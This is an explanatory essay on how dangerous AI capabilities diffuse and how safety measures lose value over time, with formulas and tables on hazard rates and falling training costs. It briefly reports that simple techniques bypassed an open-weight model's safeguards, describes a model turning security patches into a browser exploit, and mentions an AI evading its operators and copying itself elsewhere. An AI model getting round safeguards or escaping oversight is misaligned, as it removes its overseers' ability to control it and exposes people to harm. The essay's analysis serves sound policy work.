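# Ordering AI safety measures by how long they stay useful as dangerous capabilities spread

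## How dangerous AI capabilities spread, and why timing matters

An AI capability rarely stays with the company that first builds it. If only one or two laboratories' models can do a task in spring, a freely downloadable model may be able to do it by autumn. AI policy researchers call this spread diffusion. The diffusion of most capabilities is beneficial, giving more people access to things like cheaper translation and better software. But the diffusion of a few, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to produce a pathogen, also gives more people the means to do serious harm.

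Governments and AI companies can take many measures against that harm, and some stay useful longer than others. Guarding a model against thieves does little once someone has stolen it, while repairing the software that attackers would target still protects people after every attacker has the model. Decision-makers usually have to choose what to do first without knowing when a dangerous capability will arrive or how fast it will spread.

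### Weights, and who holds them

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model's outputs are good. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026, has 753 billion of them, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one or two bytes per number, the file is roughly one terabyte, about what an ordinary external hard drive holds. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 30 countries and international organisations advise on. Copying the trained model costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it without repeating the training.

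Outsiders can use a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls, such as a chat application or a programming interface for other companies' software. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Some developers of closed models let customers do a little extra training, and some developers of open-weight models also publish the training code and data. For timing, though, the moment that matters is when the file containing the model's weights leaves the developer's machines.

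While the developer keeps the weights private, it can watch for misuse, ban accounts, fix a weak safeguard for every user at once or withdraw the model. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights permanently ends all of these options. The safeguards that remain are those trained into the model, chiefly a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and users can often remove that tendency with further training. Open weights also have benefits. Researchers can study the model directly, users can keep sensitive data on their own computers, and people without a large budget can adapt the model to, say, a language that commercial developers neglect.

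### What counts as dangerous

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could substantially help someone cause severe harm. How much a model helps is best judged by comparing what people can do with it to what they can do without it, so a model that repeats what a search engine would have found adds little.

AISI made such a comparison in biology, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from genetic material. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if one in ten people could write a feasible protocol without AI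 (a figure chosen for illustration), multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise that to about one in three. Producing a virus would still require someone with the right materials and skills to carry out the protocol.

The hacking example is more complete. Mozilla publishes repairs to security flaws in its Firefox browser some time before the update reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the published repairs. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked back from the repair to the flaw and built a website that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. The method compromised six recent releases of Firefox. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) cautions against reading too much into a single exploit, because a criminal would still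 have to bring victims to the website and make use of the stolen files. But the model did the step that used to need a skilled specialist.

### Five routes

Capabilities diffuse by at least five routes.

- In independent development, another developer trains a model to the same level without any help from the first.
- Cheaper training, through better methods and better chips, brings that level within the budget of developers who could not have afforded it a year earlier.
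- With published weights, a developer hands the capability to everyone at once, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 after announcing a two-week delay because of the model's hacking skill, a delay covered in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).
- Theft puts a closed model's file in the hands of an intruder or a dishonest employee; Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.
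- Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which takes access to the stronger model's interface and no break-in.

Dangerous capabilities spread faster by some routes than by others. Theft or publication gives a group the whole model at once. Falling costs spread a capability gradually, and there may be no particular day when anyone notices that it has become affordable. A measure that closes one route leaves the others open. For example, perfect security around a model's weights would not delay a rival laboratory that was about to reach the same level by itself.

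### Why nobody can take it back

After a developer publicly releases a model, nobody knows how many copies exist or where they are, so the model cannot be recovered the way a stolen object can. Hosting platforms can delete it from their own sites, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but someone more determined can get the file from anyone who saved it. The developer also cannot fix copies on other people's machines, because their owners can ignore updates.

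Models can also become more capable after release. Programmers add software, known as scaffolding, that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolding raised success rates on one standard test of software engineering by almost 40% over the best model with minimal scaffolding. A developer may therefore correctly judge a model harmless on the day of release, but better scaffolding could make the same model dangerous within a year.

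Published knowledge is even harder to withdraw. Once enough people have read how a training method works, or how to make a pathogen more transmissible, removing the paper from a website changes little. The Firefox experiment depends on this kind of knowledge, since each published fix shows a careful reader where the vulnerability was. Mozilla can make that knowledge much less useful to attackers by getting the update to users sooner. After a capability or a piece of knowledge has spread, most of the useful work that remains is protecting the targets in ways like this.

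### Fixed-capability and frontier targets

Policies to "control advanced AI" can have opposite prospects, depending on what they try to control. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes two kinds of target. A frontier target covers whichever models are the best at the time, so it moves as models improve. A fixed-capability target covers a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid, and the aim is to keep that ability from spreading.

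Building the best model has grown steadily more expensive, but the cost of matching any given past model falls quickly. In Toner's account, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching a dangerous level of capability costs $100 million at first and that the cost falls by 90% each year. In the first year, a regulator has to watch a few large companies and some governments. After three years the cost is $100,000, which a criminal gang could pay. The same rule must then bind far more people, and enforcing it means looking into smaller and more private places.

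Toner compares this with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors begin with enrichment plants, which are large and few. Eventually they have to suspect anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real bombs never became easier to build in this way, which is one reason controls on nuclear material are a poor guide to controls on AI.

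Whether a policy is reasonable depends on what it targets. Export controls on chips will not stop somebody from putting eight of them in a basement, but they have a much better chance of limiting who can assemble the hundreds of thousands that a frontier training run may need.

Most worries about misuse concern fixed levels of capability, since a badly defended hospital network does not become harder to break into when a better model comes out. Better defences do make it harder, and some people conclude from this that the frontier matters after all, because defenders with the best models could always stay ahead of attackers with older ones. Toner grants that this can work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one part of a wider effort to prepare. It works only if the hospital has installed the better defences, which having a better model does not guarantee.

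### The adaptation buffer

If a fixed level of capability will eventually spread, it is important to use the time before then well. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. During the buffer, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do but cannot do yet.

One buffer has already mostly run out. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3 had similarly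 strong abilities and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. But a gap of about five months is consistent with AISI and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking.

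Even in hindsight, it is hard to say exactly when this buffer ended. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and confirming known flaws, slightly above the 83.8% scored by Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. But GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4% at building attacks on hardened software, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. So the buffer may have ended for finding flaws but not for the closely related skill of building attacks.

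For a month or so after the release, Lambert saw little public sign of new harm and argued that a downloadable Mythos would have looked more like an acceleration of existing trouble than a step change. Then a rush of disclosures in October revealed critical flaws in widely used software. Lambert still largely holds the original view, but nervously. The events so far fit two explanations: the head start may have worked, or the early warnings may have exaggerated the danger.

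Modest delays, such as keeping a new model private for some months, lengthen the buffer by postponing wide availability. Better forecasting also lengthens it by letting defenders start sooner, in some cases before the capability has fully arrived. Toner believed that defenders could already start preparing for models that help novices create known pathogens, because developers' own tests showed that models were approaching this ability.

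Whether a buffer is long enough depends on the measure's lead time, which is the time from deciding on the measure to its working in practice. Five months is enough to repair many software flaws, but it is of little use for securing the supply chain for data centre hardware, which Bengio and colleagues expect to take years, or for developing a vaccine against every strain of influenza.

### What has to come first

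A time-limited measure loses most of its value once a particular event has happened, as weight security does once the weights are stolen. A lasting measure still protects after a capability has spread, even if it is introduced late. It is hard to tell which measures must come before a capability spreads and which can follow, and then to decide what to do first when no one knows when these events will happen. Putting time-limited measures first is too simple a rule, because a lasting measure that takes five years to prepare may need to start today, and a time-limited one may already be too late to be worth pursuing.

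The main concern throughout is misuse, meaning people using AI to do harm. Societies have long experience in coping with the misuse of new tools, and Toner presents the adaptation buffer as a variation on that practice. The case for adapting afterwards is weaker when the AI system itself is the danger. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Adaptation works by trial and repair, so it cannot deal with a failure that is irreversible. Toner says the argument for adaptation buffers does not cover this risk, and is much less hopeful about it.

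*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent, whether by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying their effects. One of its three worked examples is a loss of control to AI decision-makers. If people hand over decisions gradually, they may well have time to notice and reverse course. They would have much less time if an AI system evaded its operators and copied itself elsewhere, so most of the protection against that danger has to be in place beforehand.

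## Sorting measures by how their value changes over time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes harm from AI as a chain. A developer builds a capability, the capability diffuses, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. The paper calls measures "capability-modifying" if they act on the first two links, changing what AI systems can do or who can get them. Examples include guarding weights, limiting chip sales, training a model to refuse and keeping a discovery unpublished. Measures that act later in the chain, such as backup power for a hospital, leave AI as it is and change what it can damage.

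Most capability-modifying measures work only for a limited time, because they depend on few people having a particular resource or ability. By 2024, according to the same paper, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its leading model of 2020.

But a measure's category is only a first guess at how its value will change. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes how two researchers in 2021 altered a drug-discovery program to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 toxins. Limits on advanced chips would not have prevented that. Anderljung and Hazell expect more from requiring chemical synthesis companies to screen their orders. Screening also restricts a capability, since a poisoner needs chemicals as well as a design, but it stays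 useful for longer because chemicals cannot be downloaded. Enriched uranium, another physical bottleneck, made nuclear nonproliferation partly enforceable, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

### Questions to ask of any measure

Five questions sort measures more reliably than the category does.

1. What event ends its value?
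2. Whom does it delay?
3. What value remains after the event?
4. How long is its lead time?
5. Would anyone notice that it had expired?

Weight security stops being useful once the people it is meant to keep out get the model by theft or a comparable one by another route. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives each route a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it succeeds, given that it has not succeeded yet. If the routes are independent, their rates add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that theft has a rate of 0.3 a year, publication of a comparable open-weight model 0.7, and development by a hostile group 1.0. The total is 2 a year, so the average wait is six months. Perfect security would remove only the theft, lengthening the average wait to about seven months. The rates can't simply be added if one event speeds up several routes, as a leaked training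 method would.

It also matters whether anyone can undo the event. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute grades 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse and the untracked spread of chips as difficult to reverse. A state's refusal to accept inspections is reversible, so a measure that depends on inspections may become useful again.

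A measure delays only people who have no other way to get the capability. A foreign intelligence service may be able to steal a model or train its own, but a lone extortionist probably has to wait until one is available to download. For the same reason, some value usually remains after the event. Skilled users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, but Commey points out that the safeguards can still deter casual users. Anderljung and Hazell also think it is worth reducing the number of people who can do harm, even if some get around the restriction.

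A useful starting point for estimating a measure's lead time is how much of the technology already exists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades several dozen measures on this. Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers gets "high", meaning no technological hurdles. Weight security gets "medium", meaning significant effort, and chips that verify their own location get "low", meaning that no working prototype existed. The grades leave out politics, and legislation can take years even for a measure with no technological hurdles.

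A long head start can be almost useless if defenders are slow to put protections in place. Commey considers a developer that gives selected defenders a model one year before releasing it. In one example, the defenders take two years on average to put protections in place, while skilled adversaries take three months on average to find a substitute for the model. The defenders have an 11% chance of finishing before the model is released and before the adversaries find a substitute. Extending the head start forever would barely raise that chance, because the adversaries would still finish first eight times in nine.

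Measures often expire without anyone noticing. Barnett finds no clear "points of no return", because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or can reliably measure whether a given model is dangerous enough to matter. Safeguards on closed models, for example, depend on those models staying ahead of open-weight ones. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that using more computing power to run a model can shrink this lead. One such technique brought a small open-weight Qwen model level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A safeguard can therefore expire because somebody publishes a better way to run an old model, without a new release to alert people.

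Compute thresholds, which are rules that apply to any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, can stop working long before outsiders notice. In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to his account in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a threshold at that level could miss capable models, and relying on it had already left an incident involving the model-hosting platform Hugging Face outside the rules. Laboratories usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders learned of the problem only because Anthropic chose to publish. The threshold may still cover the largest Claude models. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong,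 one commenter replied that "most" leaves room for those models to have used more.

### Two curves

A time-limited measure is worth V if it is in place before a particular event and nothing otherwise. If the event has a constant hazard rate λ, the chance that it has not happened by time s is e^(−λs), so a measure finished at time s has an expected value of V·e^(−λs).

A lasting measure is worth W for each year it protects people after the capability has diffused. Nobody needs it before then, so value is lost only if diffusion comes before the measure is finished at time s, and only for the gap between the two. The chance that diffusion has happened by time u is 1 − e^(−λu). Integrating this chance from now until s gives the expected length of the gap, and multiplying by W gives the expected loss, W·[s − (1 − e^(−λs))/λ].

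With λ = 2 a year and s = half a year, the time-limited measure keeps e^(−1), or 37%, of its value. The lasting measure loses 0.5 − 0.632/2, or about 0.18 years of protection. The same hazard rate gives these results for other finishing dates:

| Finished after | Time-limited measure: expected share of value kept | Lasting measure: expected protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 85% | 2 days |
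| 3 months | 61% | 19 days |
| 6 months | 37% | 67 days |
| 1 year | 14% | 207 days |
| 2 years | 2% | 551 days |

The time-limited measure loses 15% of its value in the first month of delay, while the lasting measure loses almost nothing. By the second year, the time-limited measure has little value left, and the lasting measure loses 344 days of protection during that year. The two columns have different units, so choosing between the measures also requires estimates of V and W.

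Few measures lose all their value after the event. If a share r remains, the expected worth becomes V·[r + (1 − r)·e^(−λs)]. In the half-year case, a safeguard that keeps 30% of its value because it still deters casual users would be worth 56% of V, instead of 37%.

The constant hazard rate is a simplification. When a capability steadily becomes cheaper, the hazard rises, so the value of a time-limited measure falls slowly at first and steeply later. The formulas also treat finishing early as harmless, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that policymakers who act too early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures.

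### Ten measures sorted

The table shows how the questions apply to ten common measures. The lead times are rough judgements, where "short" means months and "long" means a year or more. Synthesis screening here means DNA manufacturers checking whether an ordered sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen.

| Measure | Type | What ends most of its value | What remains | Lead time | Would anyone notice? |
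|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Time-limited, but starts again with each model | Theft, or a comparable model reaching the same people | Protection of later models | Long against skilled attackers | Perhaps not, since a thief leaves the original in place |
| Chip export controls | Mixed | Buyers hold enough chips for the capability in question | Limits on the largest training runs | Short to announce, long to enforce | Partly; smuggled chips leave few records |
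| Closed-model safeguards | Time-limited | Open-weight parity | Deterrence of casual users | Short | Yes, if someone keeps testing open-weight models |
| Compute thresholds | Time-limited, but renewable | Developers can train dangerous models below the threshold | Coverage of the largest training runs | Short where a regulator can reset the number | Often not, since training figures are secret |
| Withheld research | Time-limited | A leak or independent discovery | Some delay for people who miss the leak | Short, but must precede publication | A leak, yes; a secret rediscovery, no |
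| Synthesis screening | Lasting | Attackers can make DNA without ordering it | Obstacles for everyone who still has to order | Long | Partly, through sales of DNA-making machines |
| Software patching | Lasting, with a separate race for each flaw | For one flaw, an attack before users install the repair | Protection from later attacks on that flaw | Short for most software, long for old equipment | Not always; intruders hide |
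| Protective stockpiles | Lasting | The stock runs out or decays | Factories that can make more | Long | Yes, by counting |
| Liability | Lasting | No single event, though it is weak against people whom courts cannot find | Compensation, and pressure on companies to take care | Long | Yes, through court cases |
| Insurance | Lasting | Insurers stop covering the risk | Payments under existing policies | Short to long, depending on the data insurers have | Yes, when policies exclude the risk |

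### Measures that belong in both groups

Export controls on chips eventually stop limiting who can reach any given capability, but they still limit who can reach the newest ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains why by separating two effects of better training methods. The access effect lets a developer with a medium budget reach a capability that only the richest developer had before. The performance effect lets the richest developer use the same improvement to reach a new capability.

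Controls on the frontier can also fail if a rival learns to make its own chips or buys enough before the rules take effect. Barnett expects tracking new chips to be considerably easier than tracking those already sold, because so few factories make them. A control that comes too late for chips already sold can still work for future ones. It is much less useful against a dangerous model that already exists, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few.

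Weight security can become useful again with each new model. If a company finishes its defences a month after a model is stolen, they are too late for that model but can still protect the next one. How much this helps depends on which capabilities the company wants to keep from the thief. If the stolen model can already help a novice attack a power grid, protecting its successors will not take that ability back, but it will still deny the thief any new capabilities they have.

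A regulator can keep a compute threshold covering the same level of capability by lowering it over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. The regulator would have to cut the threshold to a tenth about every two years at the slow rate and about every seven months at the fast one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can update its threshold without full parliamentary approval, which makes frequent updates at least possible. But each cut extends the rules to more developers, including smaller ones.

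Lowering the threshold also leaves some gaps open. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the European threshold of 10^25 operations as still in force, and finds that it doesn't count the computing done when a model is used. With enough computing at that point, a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that further training of an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the original computing. Regulators could instead set limits on what training achieves. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) examines one possible measure, which is how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. It would reflect more efficient methods in that stage, but not the problem-solving skill that models gain in the second stage.

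### Sorting errors

A measure that stays useful late may still need to be started early. Protective masks are as useful in the tenth year after a capability spreads as in the first, but they have to be made before the outbreak. At the same hazard rate of 2 a year, postponing a lasting measure by six months reduces expected protection by about 85 days if the measure has a lead time of one month. If the lead time is two years, the reduction is about 180 days, almost the entire delay, because the capability will very probably have spread before the measure is ready.

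Similarly, a liability rule for AI can change a company's precautions only if the company knows about it while still deciding what to build and release. Courts award damages after the harm, but a liability rule can work earlier by giving companies a reason to prevent it. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of American law, which lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges above $50, so banks bear most of the loss and have a reason to invest in security. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points to an existing rule for AI, a European directive that makes commercial suppliers of software, including AI, liable for defective products without proof of fault.

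A close expiry date doesn't indicate the size of a measure's benefit, V, though people also tend to treat the measure that expires soonest as the most important. If a measure only gives defenders more time, V depends on how they use it, and may be close to zero if they do nothing. A close date can even be a reason to give up on a measure. If the event has a hazard rate of 12 a year and the measure takes six months to finish, the chance of finishing in time is e^(−6), or about one in 400.

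A third mistake is to give a measure a single figure for delay when it delays some people longer than others. In Commey's baseline, which uses assumed rather than measured values, skilled adversaries find a substitute for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70. After one year, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders are still waiting, so withholding the model holds back a larger share of the defenders. Almost all casual wrongdoers are also still waiting, if they have no other route. These figures alone don't justify releasing the model, because release would equip the casual wrongdoers at once and nobody could reverse it. An average over the three groups would hide this trade-off, so when delays differ this much, each group needs its own row in the table.

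## Estimating how fast a given capability becomes cheap

How long a time-limited measure stays useful against a criminal gang depends partly on when the gang can afford the capability. Estimating that date requires knowing what the capability costs today, how much the gang can spend, and how fast the cost is falling. The rate of decline is usually the hardest to estimate.

### How spending becomes performance

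Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown give a simple model of falling costs in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A developer spends i dollars on computing. The price performance of the hardware, f_h, determines how many arithmetic operations those dollars buy. The efficiency of the algorithms, f_a, determines how much performance p the developer gets from those operations, for example how well the trained model predicts text. Putting the two steps together gives:

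p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both steps improve over time. The paper cites estimates that AI chips doubled their operations per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Those are yearly factors of about 1.4 and 2.5, so together they would cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year. Actual costs fell at a similar rate of about 3.8-fold a year, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, for training a model to recognise 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used test.

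The same improvements have an access effect and a performance effect. Suppose that no developer can yet afford to train a model with capability X. After one round of improvements, the largest investor can. After a second round a medium-sized company can, and after a third an individual can. By then the largest investor has used the same improvements to train models with capabilities well beyond X.

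This example assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, everyone gets the same improvements, and nobody uses a model that somebody else trained. The first two assumptions understate the leaders' advantage. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, and leading companies increasingly keep their best methods secret. The third assumption makes diffusion look slower than it is, because anyone can skip the training if a developer publishes the weights or a thief leaks them.

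Developers may also not know a capability's starting cost until a model has it, because a capability may appear quite suddenly even though performance improves smoothly. Some dangerous capabilities may never be expensive. AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth as many as GPT-3. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon.

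### Will the leaders stay ahead?

If the performance effect keeps the largest investors ahead, they may be able to use their better models for defence, for instance by finding software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. Pilz, Heim and Brown see limits to this. A lead helps little in a task with a performance ceiling, since smaller developers eventually reach the ceiling too. Some fields may also favour attackers so strongly that a better model can't make up for it. For example, defenders with an excellent protein predictor may still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a worse one.

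Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson doubt that the lead will last. Their paper *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* compares two developers who both start with a training budget of $1,000. One increases its budget 3.6-fold every year, and the "meek" one never does. They measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The gap in loss first widens and then shrinks, because each further improvement takes more computing than the last, while better chips and algorithms keep improving the meek developer's models. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy summarises the paper in *Why "Meek," Low-Budget Models Could Soon Match High-Budget Performance* (2026).

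A simplified calculation shows why. Loss has a floor because text can't be predicted perfectly. The calculation assumes that the loss above this floor is proportional to effective computing raised to the power −0.15, and that better chips and algorithms let each dollar buy four times as much effective computing every year. The meek developer's effective computing then grows 4-fold a year and the leader's 14.4-fold. The gap between their losses, as a share of the above-floor loss they both started with, is 14% after one year and peaks at about 24% in the fourth. It falls to 11% after ten years and below 2% after twenty. By then the leader is spending over 100 billion times as much as the meek developer, which no real company could do.

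However, models with similar loss can differ greatly in what they can do. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. The scores come from tests with differing set-ups, so small differences may mean little. Most of the extra ability came from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan notes that loss doesn't capture this stage. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson do expect diminishing returns from using more computing to run a model, so the leaders can't count on that for a permanent advantage either.

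They also make an exception for direct contests, where a slightly better player can keep winning. Hacking is partly such a contest, so a small lead may help defenders more than one would expect from the loss figures. Either way, a given capability keeps getting cheaper. The disagreement is over whether defenders will still have something better once it is cheap. It seems safer for defenders to use their lead to repair flaws while it is large, because the repairs will last even if the lead later disappears.

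### Three costs

A group that wants a capability may face the cost of training a model to that level, running a model that somebody else has trained, or copying a stronger one. People often quote a single rate at which AI is getting cheaper, without distinguishing between these costs.

**Training.** The most useful recent estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. To separate better algorithms from bigger training runs, they looked at three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Within a generation, the small and large models share the same methods and data, so the differences between them show what extra computing buys. The fitted relationship is:

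capability = k·ln(training operations) + b

Here k is the gain from more computing and b is the quality of the methods. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The range around that 6 runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50, and most of the uncertainty comes from k. The LLaMA 3.1 models alone imply a 20-fold yearly fall, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why these models differ so much from the two earlier generations, which imply 4-fold and 5-fold. Using only the models with the most efficient methods, instead of the most capable models, gives a central estimate of 9-fold.

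These figures measure operations, but hardware is also getting cheaper. If chips still double their operations per dollar every two years, a 6-fold fall in operations in a year cuts the dollar cost about 8.5-fold.

Estimates of how fast running costs fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a finding that the price of text from models at a given capability level may be falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites results showing that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on the mathematics test MATH 500 and 3.2-fold a year on another, AIME 2024.

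Lower running costs mostly let someone who already has a suitable model make more attempts. A year later, the Firefox attack that GLM-5.3 built for about $1,000 would cost about $310 if its cost fell 3.2-fold, and about $41 if it fell 24.5-fold. A gang with $1,000 could then afford three attempts at the slower rate and 24 at the faster one.

Running costs also determine when a capability reaches ordinary computers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. That estimate is based on general tests, such as science questions and users' ratings, so the lag for a particular dangerous capability could be longer or shorter.

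**Copying.** A developer without a stronger model's weights can still copy some of its abilities through distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their training estimate because the computing in the final training run may be only part of what went into such a model. Their 6-fold rate is therefore little help in predicting how soon somebody could get a capability through distillation. That depends more on when a stronger model becomes available to query and how well its developer guards against copying. If the weights are stolen or published, the capability becomes available to others on that date.

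### Working out a date

Suppose a capability costs C today, a group can spend B, and the cost falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the cost is C/g^t. The group can afford it when this equals B, which gives:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

If C is $100 million, B is $100,000 and g is 6, then t is ln(1,000)/ln(6), or about 3.9 years. Including the hardware improvement raises g to about 8.5 and reduces t to 3.2 years.

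The table gives the number of years for the training cost to fall from $100 million to each of three budgets. The growth factors come from Ho and colleagues' estimates, which don't include the effect of cheaper hardware.

| Yearly fall in cost | Where the figure comes from | $10 million budget | $1 million budget | $100,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Low end for the most efficient models | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
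| 6-fold | Central estimate | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 9-fold | Central estimate for the most efficient models | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 20-fold | LLaMA 3.1 models alone | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 50-fold | High end | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

At the very lowest estimate, 1-fold, the cost never falls and the group never gets there.

Errors in C and B have a fairly small effect on the date because the formula uses their logarithms. If the cost falls 6-fold a year, a twofold error in the starting cost moves the date by less than five months. An error in g matters more the further away the date is. Between the top and bottom rows of the table, the wait differs by about a year and a half for the $10 million budget and by four and a half years for the $100,000 budget.

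g may also differ between large and small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses evidence that many new methods help a lot in very large training runs but little or not at all in small ones. If so, a rate measured at the frontier will underestimate how long capabilities take to reach small budgets. For example, if the cost fell 6-fold a year until it reached $1 million and 3-fold a year after that, the $100,000 group would wait 4.7 years instead of 3.9. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test for this.

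But progress may have sped up since their study. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital. Measures of capability haven't accelerated as much, and researchers disagree about why. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic expects progress to keep accelerating as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger. It therefore makes sense to calculate the date with at least two or three values of g, and to be suspicious of a plan that works with only one.

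The formula estimates when a group could afford the computing for its own training run. A lack of data or skilled engineers could delay the group further. But a group that only needs to run a model may get the capability much earlier, because somebody else may already have paid for the training and published the model. That is how a capability can reach consumer graphics cards within about a year, even though the formula gives nearly four years for a developer with $100,000. For a lone wrongdoer, the running cost and the publication date usually matter more than the training cost, which matters most for states and companies that can't get the weights any other way.

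### Why compute thresholds go out of date

The same formula shows how quickly a legal threshold can stop covering a capability. If training a capability takes 10^26 operations today and that number falls 6-fold a year, it will reach 10^25 after about 15 months and 10^24 after about 31. Cheaper chips don't affect this calculation because the threshold is set in operations.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which suggests that some of this has already happened. Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital. The count includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN points out, so the figures aren't low because that stage was left out.

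When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, it described the law's threshold of 10^26 training operations as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers, IT之家 reports. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. At the 6-fold rate, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress.

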